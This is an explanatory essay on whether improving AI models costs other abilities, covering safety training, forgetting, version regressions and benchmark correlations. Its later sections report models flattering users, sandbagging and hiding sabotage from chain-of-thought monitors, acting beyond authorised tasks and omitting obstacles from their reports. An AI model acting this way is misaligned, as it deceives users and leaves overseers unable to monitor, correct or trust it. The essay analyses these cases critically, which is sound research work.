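The worry that making a model better behaved will make it less capable predates reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of this "alignment tax" to 2021. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3 on human preferences. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but it did worse on several public tests of reading and translation. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning, so the model kept training on its old task while it learned the new one.

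In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a much larger loss in s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another team had made from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 examples of refusals. They tested two versions of the examples, one with the same short thought before every refusal and one with long reasoning before each refusal. The table gives the model's average accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

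| Model | Reasoning (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model far more willing to give harmful answers. Training on short refusals then reversed that change but left the model worse at reasoning than the original Qwen model. A likely explanation is that the examples, which were meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, also taught it to stop thinking early.

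Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards, but their results from other models complicate this. Training LIMO-32B on refusals with long reasoning lowered its accuracy on a science test from 49.5% to 41.4% without making it safer, as the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Training a DeepSeek model on the same examples lowered its science accuracy by only one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a closely related DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled what the trained model would have written.

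The experiment's safety stage also contained no reasoning problems, so it did not test the obvious way to prevent the loss, which is to train safety and reasoning together. Developers do take this precaution. For example, DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a final stage that trains for helpfulness and harmlessness while continuing to improve reasoning.

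Researchers have tried several other remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. Another, model merging, combines the weights from before and after training. If a weight was 0.2 before training and 0.6 after it, a merged model might use 0.4, to try to keep most of the new behaviour and most of the old skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging worked best in a study where preference training had damaged translation, reading comprehension and question answering, though a slight loss remained. The survey defines the safety tax as something that safety training "inevitably" causes, but the evidence it cites doesn't support a claim that strong, because nobody has shown that the loss would remain with a better method.

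### Why the training method matters

One explanation for the contrast between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is how far each method moves the model's outputs from what it produced before. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

drift = sum over all outputs x of p_new(x) × ln(p_new(x) / p_old(x))

Here p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities of output x before and after training. The drift is zero if these probabilities are unchanged, and large if the new model often produces outputs that the old one almost never did.

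Suppose a model can attempt a mathematics problem in three ways. It uses a faulty method 69% of the time, a sound method of its own 30% of the time, and a teacher's equally sound method 1% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions pushes the teacher's method towards 100%, and the drift from the original model approaches ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer. The model uses its own sound method 30 times as often as the teacher's, so most of the rewarded answers come from its own method. If that method ends up at 100%, the drift is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2. Both models now solve the problem every time, but the one trained by supervised fine-tuning has drifted nearly four times as far.

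Because tasks share weights, the more training changes how the model answers mathematics problems, the more likely it is to change how the model responds on other tasks, even though the training didn't target them.

Measurements by Huan and colleagues fit this account. They compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions that contained no long reasoning. On mathematics problems, the drift was 0.372 after fine-tuning and 0.084 after reinforcement learning. On a test of following instructions, it was 0.283 after fine-tuning and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changed the model mainly on the task it was trained on, whereas fine-tuning changed it about three-quarters as much on an unrelated task as on the trained one. The fine-tuned model's score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 41.4, while the score of the model trained with reinforcement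 learning rose to 70.0.

Not every measure of drift predicts forgetting, though. Huan and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal activity had moved. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shift was 36.9 after reinforcement learning, 38.2 after fine-tuning with long reasoning and 113.7 after fine-tuning without it. The corresponding scores were 53.2, 21.1 and 29.0, so two models with almost the same shift had the best and worst scores. The number of changed weights is no better a guide, since Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning changed a similar proportion of them. Fine-tuning can still change the weights far more in total, as Zhu and colleagues found, because it can change a similar number of weights by larger amounts.

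The drift in outputs is the most promising of these measures, but a comparison of so few models can't show that it predicts forgetting in general. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers would be a good test. This is supervised training, but on examples the model was already likely to produce. If forgetting depends on drift rather than the training method, the model should forget about as little as one trained with reinforcement learning.

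Reinforcement learning objectives also often include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, as in the versions of PPO and GRPO that Chauhan and colleagues used. Some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage could come from that penalty, and developers could add a similar one to supervised fine-tuning.

Low drift offers only limited protection. If the model in the example never used a sound method, reinforcement learning would have no correct answer to reward, which is part of the dispute over whether it can add new abilities at all. Low drift also does not protect behaviour that competes with the reward. When Song and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, "I don't know" disappeared because it earned no reward, while a guess sometimes did. An instruction to avoid commas is similar, since a reward for correct mathematics does not depend on following it. This helps to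 explain why the clearest losses from reinforcement learning are in how a model answers the problems it is practising, whereas supervised fine-tuning also damaged unrelated tasks.

### From small open models to commercial ones

All the models trained in the five experiments with scores above are based on Qwen, except one Llama model from Meta, and none has more than 32 billion parameters. The training usually focused on one kind of problem. Large commercial models have more capacity to keep tasks separate, and their developers train them on a mixture of many tasks, test the result and adjust the mixture. These experiments therefore probably overstate the losses in commercial models.

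There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A commercial developer does far more post-training than a university group can afford, so its model has more opportunity to drift. The model also starts with well-developed skills, such as following instructions, that a base model has barely acquired and so can't lose. Size alone doesn't protect a model from a poor training recipe either. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Safety Tax* lost 31 points of reasoning accuracy after training on only 1,000 examples.

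The experiments are more useful for judging what kind of loss can occur than for predicting its size. Most of the losses in this section were avoidable, since a different recipe removed or reduced them with the same model and a similar budget:

| Loss | Change that avoided or reduced it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and instructions, after mathematics training | Reinforcement learning instead of imitation | No loss on the twelve benchmarks |
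| Refusal of unanswerable problems | 10% unanswerable problems in the mixture | Up to 10 points of accuracy on one competition set, little or none on most others |
| Instructions within mathematics problems | A limit of 4,000 tokens instead of 8,000 | One prompt in 420 |
| Reading and translation, after preference training | Pre-training text in the mixture, or merging | A slight loss |
| Reasoning, after safety training | Refusals with long reasoning | 7 points, and much less safety |

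The last row is the best candidate for a real trade-off, since the gentler method also achieved much less. However, it compares only two sets of examples, and neither included reasoning problems. Experiments like these can show that a loss was avoidable by finding one remedy that works, but they can't prove that a model has reached the frontier, because an untested remedy might still work.

A fix can also look complete because researchers tested too little. Song and colleagues would have missed the loss of refusals if they had measured only accuracy on solvable problems. In their audit of reasoning distillation, Pope and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by searching for changes without a list of expected ones.

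Almost no experiments have tested the part of the trade-off claim about the limits of basic techniques, which implies that the same gain should cause larger losses elsewhere in a model that is already well trained. The experiment by Fu and colleagues provides weak evidence, because it included two Qwen models that had already specialised in mathematics. With 7 billion parameters, the specialised model gained 12 points in mathematics from reinforcement learning and followed all the instructions on 8 fewer prompts, while the general model gained 15 points and lost 23 prompts. The specialised model therefore lost fewer prompts per point gained, but it also had less to lose, since it had followed all the instructions on only 41 prompts before the training, compared with 67 for the general model. A proper test would apply the same training to a series of increasingly capable models with similar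 scores on the skill at risk, and measure whether each additional point of improvement reduces that skill more than the last.

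## What changes when one version replaces another

Outsiders can't run such experiments on commercial models, because the developer controls the training. But anyone with access to two versions can give both the same questions and count what the new one gains and loses. Finding the cause of a loss requires further evidence, such as the developer's account or the behaviour of later versions.

### The same questions for both versions

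Suppose an old version answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly and a new one answers 410. The score rises from 80% to 82%, but sorting the questions by which versions answered them correctly gives more detail.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 370 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

The versions agree on 430 questions, which can't help to decide which version is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other 70 questions would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The gap between gains and losses would then typically be about √70, or 8.4. The actual gap is 10. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, compares the squares of these two numbers:

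statistic = (gained - lost)² / (gained + lost) = (40 - 30)² / 70 = 1.43

Researchers usually call a difference significant if the statistic exceeds 3.84, which would happen by chance 5% of the time. Here the statistic is 1.43, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 23% of the time, so the net gain is not significant. With 70 changed answers, the new version would have needed at least 44 gains against 26 losses to reach significance. If it had gained 10 answers and lost none, its score would still be 410, but the statistic would be 10, which is strong evidence of improvement.

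The overall score barely moved, but 30 of the old version's 400 correct answers, or 7.5%, are now wrong. The 40 gains elsewhere do little to help someone who relied on one of those answers. The losses matter even more if they are concentrated in one area. Suppose 20 of them were in translation, where the new version gained only two answers. The statistic for translation alone would be (2 - 20)²/22, or 14.7, strong evidence of a decline.

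But anyone who checks enough categories will find a decline somewhere. With 20 independent categories and no real change in any of them, the probability that at least one crosses the 5% significance threshold is 1 - 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A category that appears to have declined therefore needs a second test with fresh questions.

Pairing the results can also reveal losses that do not appear as wrong answers to the original questions. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) tested whether successive versions of a text classifier kept their answers when the input changed in ways that should not matter, such as extra spaces or a typing error. It counted only the questions that both versions answered correctly in their original form. In one case, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of the 7,513 counted questions on which its answer stayed the same after extra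 spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

Hossain and colleagues made 81 comparisons of this kind and flagged 16 regressions. Their classifiers are BERT-family models, which are much smaller and older than today's chatbots, so the size of the effect may differ in chatbots.

### How many losses are chance

Some of the 30 losses in the example may not be real. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Even with that randomness turned off, a commercial service can answer the same question differently, because small rounding errors depend on how its servers group requests.

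If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the probability that it is right in one run and wrong in the next is *p*(1 - *p*). This is largest, at one in four, when *p* is one half. Suppose the old version always gets 360 questions right, always gets 60 wrong and has an even chance on each of the remaining 80. It will average 400 correct answers. From one run to the next, it will lose about 20 correct answers and gain about 20, although the model has not changed.

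Interpreting the new version's 30 losses therefore requires running the old version again and comparing its two sets of results. On these numbers, chance accounts for about 20 of the losses, which leaves about ten, or 2.5% of the earlier successes. Questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong are common near the limit of its ability, as METR found with GPT-5.

Repeated runs can also identify the individual questions on which the new version does worse. The tester can run each version five times and look for questions that the old version always gets right and the new one always gets wrong. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, this pattern would appear once in 1,024 cases, so the 80 uncertain questions would produce fewer than 0.1 false alarms on average. But the method needs ten runs of the test instead of two, and it misses questions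 on which the new version has only become less reliable.

### Differences that do not come from the model

A drop in score that persists over repeated runs may still come from the test conditions. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and a new version may reason less by default. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as giving better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Comparing two versions at their default settings may therefore measure a change in effort, and a skill that seems to have disappeared could return at a higher setting. A fair test compares scores over a range of settings, or at the same cost.

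Performance also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and determines when it has finished. The harness accounted for the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. A harness that engineers designed around the old version's behavior can put the new version at a disadvantage.

A prompt tuned for the old version can make the new one look worse than it is. Suppose the old version scores 80% with instructions that a company has refined over months, and the new version scores 74% with the same instructions. After the company spends a week rewriting the instructions, the new version scores 84%. Performance did drop on the day of the switch, but the new model was not worse at the task. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* advises companies to retest their prompts whenever the default model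 changes.

Contaminated tests usually cause the opposite error by hiding losses. A test is contaminated if its questions were in the training data, which is more likely for a newer model because its data usually run to a later date. Suppose the old version scores 70% on 500 questions. If 50 of them were in the new version's training data, it might answer all 50 correctly but score only 68% on the rest. Its total would be 356, or 71%, so a real loss of two points would look like a gain of one. Questions written after both versions finished training avoid this problem.

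A model can also change without a new name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so two tests of "GPT-4o" may have used different weights. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which also kept their names.

A model's answers can get worse even if its weights stay the same. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three faults in its systems had made some Claude models' answers worse over the preceding weeks. Users had noticed the decline and suspected a change of model. Engineers could repair the faults without new training, so this kind of decline does not affect the capability frontier.

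### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

Several of these problems arose in the best-known argument over whether a chatbot had got worse. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users had been complaining that the model was getting worse, and the result seemed to prove them right.

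Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime", without being able to tell the difference. The June version had largely switched to answering "not prime". When Chen and his colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between versions, a drop of 33 points instead of the original 95. That was still a large drop, to about the level of guessing, but not the near-total collapse in the original figures.

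They also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered had fallen from 52% to 10%. The June version often surrounded its code with formatting marks, which stopped the test from running it. A person copying the code would hardly have noticed the marks, but they would have caused real problems for a company whose software ran the replies automatically. The model's behaviour had changed enough to break things people had built on it, but the original tests could not show how much ability it had lost.

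### Losses that look like side effects of rewards

The clearest published loss in factual accuracy came with OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half and found that both models had longer time horizons than other public models. But they made up more facts than the earlier reasoning model o1. The table gives results from PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people. The last row is the remainder of 100%, presumably mostly questions the model declined to answer.

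| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Made-up answers (%) | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Remainder (%) | 37 | 8 | 16 |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct ones and more false ones. The figures are consistent with this. If they are shares of all questions, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the answers are scored. o3 scores higher on accuracy alone (59 to 47), but o1 scores higher if each false answer cancels a correct one (31 to 26).

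Kalai and colleagues expect this pattern when rewards favour guessing, and Song and colleagues produced a similar shift in small models. However, OpenAI did not claim to know the cause and said more research was needed.

OpenAI's o4-mini gave fewer correct answers than o1 as well as more false ones, so more guessing alone does not explain the result. OpenAI expected this because smaller models know less about the world. Since o4-mini is a small model and o1 a large one, the comparison is better evidence of the effect of size than of what changes between successive versions. The o1 figures also came from the latest version in service, not the one OpenAI originally launched.

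The loss did not persist. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the reasoning version of GPT-5 made false claims well under half as often as o3. OpenAI's test used different prompts and allowed web searches, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done on PersonQA, but the result gives no sign that better reasoning requires more false claims.

In the same month as o3, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted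 on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The update did well on standard tests before the launch, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout ended on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

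This was an unusual trade-off because the agreeable answers that pleased people in the trial were part of the behaviour that OpenAI later judged harmful. OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing, rather than giving up one skill to gain another. Restoring the old version solved the problem but also removed whatever was useful in the update, so it does not show whether OpenAI could have kept the benefits without the flattery.

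### Effort that went elsewhere

GPT-5.2's writing is the best-known case of a developer blaming its own priorities for a model's weakness. At a developer meeting in January 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that the model's prose was unwieldy and harder to read than GPT-4.5's. He replied that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another.

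According to Search Engine Journal, Altman promised that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5. He also expected general-purpose models to dominate, and said that even coding models should write well. He evidently thought one model could be good at both, although a chief executive has an interest in being optimistic about future products.

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 before GPT-5.2, so the decline may have begun with one of those earlier models. GPT-4.5 was also unusually large and expensive, and some of its advantage may have come from its size. Both possibilities are consistent with Altman's account, but either would make neglect only part of the explanation.

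Other complaints about GPT-5.2 are harder to assess because they are one reviewer's impressions, unsupported by a paired test. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who found the model's tone flatter and its translations worse. Gupta also thought that the "instant" mode, which answers without long reasoning, had declined sharply.

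OpenAI did find one decline in the instant model in its own tests. The model scored worse than the instant version of GPT-5.1 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The reasoning model in the same release did better than its predecessor on that test. A general limit on training techniques would not by itself explain why one model improved and the other declined.

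### Is any of this a real frontier?

The stronger candidates for a real conflict come from OpenAI's models of autumn 2026. Developers read a reasoning model's intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour, usually with the help of other models. Monitorability is how well this reading detects misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage.

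The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes another result from Astra's system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests of a model. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so the decline is not just a result of Astra writing shorter answers.

This loss of monitorability could be inseparable from a gain in control. A model that can control exactly what it writes can also control what it writes in its chain of thought, so if better control makes the model more useful elsewhere, a developer may have to give up some monitorability to get it. Another possible cause is the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, in which text passes through the same layers several times before the model produces its next word. In principle, that lets a model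 reason more without writing it down. The experts in Fortune's report worried mainly that other companies would follow and go further, and did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

If the design caused the loss, another design could avoid it, though perhaps with more computation. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without, and test how well monitors detect misbehaviour in each.

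Astra also improved on two measures that often conflict. Making a model more cautious leads it to refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. OpenAI reported that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Either GPT-5.6 Sol was inside the frontier on these measures, or better methods had moved the frontier.

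Outside tests were less favourable. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised simulated attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A model can therefore behave better than an earlier one in some tests and worse in others.

OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and it did not always accurately report what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Mint adds that the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult,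 and describes a choice between persistence and staying within limits.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a developer saying that one improvement caused a loss. The explanation is plausible, because a model that learns to overcome obstacles may treat the need for permission as another obstacle. But both accounts rely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting and include no scores, and Jain's remark could also refer to the choice between an early release and a safe one. Even if persistence did cause the loss, better training might prevent it without making the model less persistent. Song and colleagues restored most refusals by adding problems for which refusing was the right answer. The equivalent here would be tasks that reward the model for stopping to ask.

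GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, provides a partial test. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the results, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through them in detail. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly in long tasks with tools, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If the tests are reliable, OpenAI released a more capable model without most of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1, but honest reporting still declined.

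The card lists other declines. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, and made both models refuse more high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers this a partial remedy. Scores fell slightly on the easier of two groups of biology tests and rose slightly overall on the harder group. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

Behaviour is also harder to compare between these versions because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the newer version can get the same score as the older one while behaving worse in ordinary use. Mowshowitz therefore argues that similar scores are a sign that behaviour has got worse. That is possible, but establishing it would take tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

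### Causes and recoveries

The table groups the main cases by their most likely cause. Most of the causes are inferences from developers' accounts, because nobody outside the companies can repeat the training.

| Release | What got worse | Most likely cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | False claims about people | Side effect of rewards | GPT-5 made fewer false claims than o3 in a different test |
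| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery and excessive agreement | Side effect of rewards | OpenAI restored the old version within days |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | Some answers | Faults in serving | Anthropic repaired them |
| GPT-5.2 | Prose | Priorities | Altman promised better writing, but the complaints supply no score to check it against |
| GPT-5.2 instant | Resistance to jailbreaks | Unknown | GPT-6 Astra was more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6.2 declined |
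| GPT-6 Astra | Monitorability | Better control of its own reasoning, or the new design | GPT-6.2 Astra declined further in some tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, unreleased | Staying within limits, honest reporting | Side effect of rewarding persistence, or a real frontier | GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but omitted more obstacles |

Monitorability is the best candidate for a real trade-off, because it fell in two successive releases while capabilities rose. However, it is a property that helps people supervise a model, not a skill such as writing or translation. A conflict between capability and supervision would be a serious safety problem, but it would not mean that improving one skill has to make another worse.

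In the other cases, if later versions regain a lost skill and keep the gains that accompanied the loss, the loss was not permanent. It could still have been unavoidable at the time, because a larger budget or a better method may have since made it possible to have both.

### Which losses become public

This record is a poor guide to how often new versions regress, because developers choose most of what the public sees. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

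A benchmark that only one developer uses can still show how that developer's models change, provided that it appears in more than one release. Of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used, 57 appeared in more than one release. The other 89 appeared in just one, so readers have no earlier or later score in the announcements to tell them whether a model improved or declined.

Selective reporting could hide many losses. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests on a new version that is no better overall than the old one, and 20 scores rise and 20 fall, through chance or real changes. If the announcement shows only the ten largest gains, readers will see an improvement in every row. The study by Baack and colleagues does not prove that developers drop benchmarks to hide losses. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were new in 2025, so some had little time to reappear, and developers have good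 reason to drop tests that have become too easy.

The benchmarks also leave out some subjects. The 15 most popular covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge, images, facts, instructions and several languages, but none tested the quality of prose. A decline like the one users complained about in GPT-5.2 could therefore go undetected by all 15. OpenAI's announcement of that model dealt mainly with spreadsheets, presentations, tools and code, and mentioned writing only briefly, as Search Engine Journal observed.

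System cards, which Baack and colleagues excluded from their study, are more informative because they often compare a model with its predecessor on the same tests and include unfavourable results. But they concentrate on safety, which helps to explain why so many of the documented losses involve refusals, honesty and monitorability. They can also make small changes look important. On one set of requests for extremist material, OpenAI reported scores of 1 for o1 and 0.93 for o4-mini. The set had only 30 prompts, and o4-mini failed two of them. McNemar's statistic for two losses and no gains is 2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

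Averages can hide larger changes in individual categories. On a harder set of harmful requests, o1 and o3 both scored 0.92 overall. But from o1 to o3, the score for threatening hate speech fell from 0.91 to 0.82, while the score for instructions on self-harm rose from 0.85 to 1.

User complaints have the opposite bias to announcements, because someone whose prompt stops working has a reason to complain, while someone whose prompt works slightly better may not notice. Neither source gives the proportion of skills that improve or decline in a typical release. To measure that, a developer would have to publish both versions' answers to the same large set of questions, chosen before anyone had seen the results.

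## Correlations across models: one general ability or many

A larger sample helps with some of these gaps, because dozens or even hundreds of models have scores on the same benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on most others. If improving one skill usually weakened another, we might expect the best coding models to do badly at something else. Whether the pattern counts against the trade-off claim depends on why the scores rise together and how much the models' budgets differ.

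### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis replaces a large table of scores with a few weighted sums that capture most of the differences between models. The steps are:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Subtract each benchmark's average and, usually, divide by its standard deviation, so that all benchmarks have the same spread.
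3. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win. This sum is the first component.
4. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first component, find the one that varies most. This is the second component, and later ones follow in the same way.
5. Divide the variance of each component (its average squared distance from its mean) by the total variance, to get its share.

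With two benchmarks, the principal components depend only on r, the correlation between the scores. It is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, -1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. When r is positive, the first component gives both benchmarks a weight of 0.71 and accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance. If r is 0.6, the first component accounts for 80% of the variance, and the second, which is the difference between the two scores, accounts for the other 20%.

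The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of benchmarks. If 40 benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would account for 2.5% of the variance. If every pair had a correlation of about 0.49, the first component would account for half.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

The first component in Epoch AI's analysis is the general factor, which accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and similar in size. They include 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond, 0.23 for the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath.

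Other researchers have found larger shares. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier figure of 66% for 591 models. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and benchmarks. Some also used factor analysis, which, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, allows for errors specific to each benchmark.

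Two skills can be almost unrelated even when the general factor is large. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores for writing code and for difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, though some of the paper's correlations come from as few as five models. The general factor may partly reflect the choice of tests. The study of 156 models treats its result as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

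Epoch AI's second component is much smaller, and it was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data of the same shape. It gives positive weights to tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task step by step with tools, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest are all OpenAI models and include both GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component describes a model's mix of strengths and weaknesses rather than its overall quality.

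The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, whose weights are all positive, so some of its own weights must be negative. This would be true even if no skill had ever harmed another, so the negative weights are not evidence of a trade-off between agentic work and mathematics. The useful information is which benchmarks have positive weights, which have negative ones, and which models stand out. Here the pattern fits Anthropic's well-known focus on agentic coding.

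Few models have taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five models with the most similar scores. This may also have affected the result by making models look more alike in their strengths than they are.

### Deep or contingent

The general factor could arise in either of two worlds that Epoch AI describes, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In the "deep" world, developers can only raise one underlying ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in improving each one because customers want them all.

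Neither world implies that training one skill damages another. In the contingent world, abilities are separate, and improving one takes only the developer's money and attention away from the others. Altman's account of GPT-5.2's prose fits this world.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent view, because Claude's strength in agentic coding did not come with exceptional mathematical ability. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, but this evidence is also ambiguous, since training on one industry's tasks might still help with many others.

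Epoch AI thinks a better test would be a new benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for. If scores on it rose with general capability, that would favour the deep view. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract the most attention, which could bias the choice of tests.

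Training experiments avoid some of these problems, but their results are mixed. Huan and colleagues found broad gains after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which fits the deep view. Bai and colleagues found weak transfer outside reasoning, which is closer to the contingent view. Spillovers are probably strong among some skills and weak among others.

### Coding against science

In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) tried to measure directly whether two capabilities reinforce each other or trade off. The study covers 34 entries for models from 10 developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. It compares their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions.

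The correlation was 0.72, so models that were better at coding were usually better at science as well. The line that best fits the scores is

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

The residual is a model's actual GPQA score minus the score the line predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench and 91.3 on GPQA. The line predicts a GPQA score of 0.513 × 80.8 + 46.4, or about 87.9, so the residual is about +3.4. Amin calls a model reasoning-rich if its residual is above +5 and coding-rich if it is below -5. A residual above +10 or below -10 counts as an "excursion" that deserves investigation.

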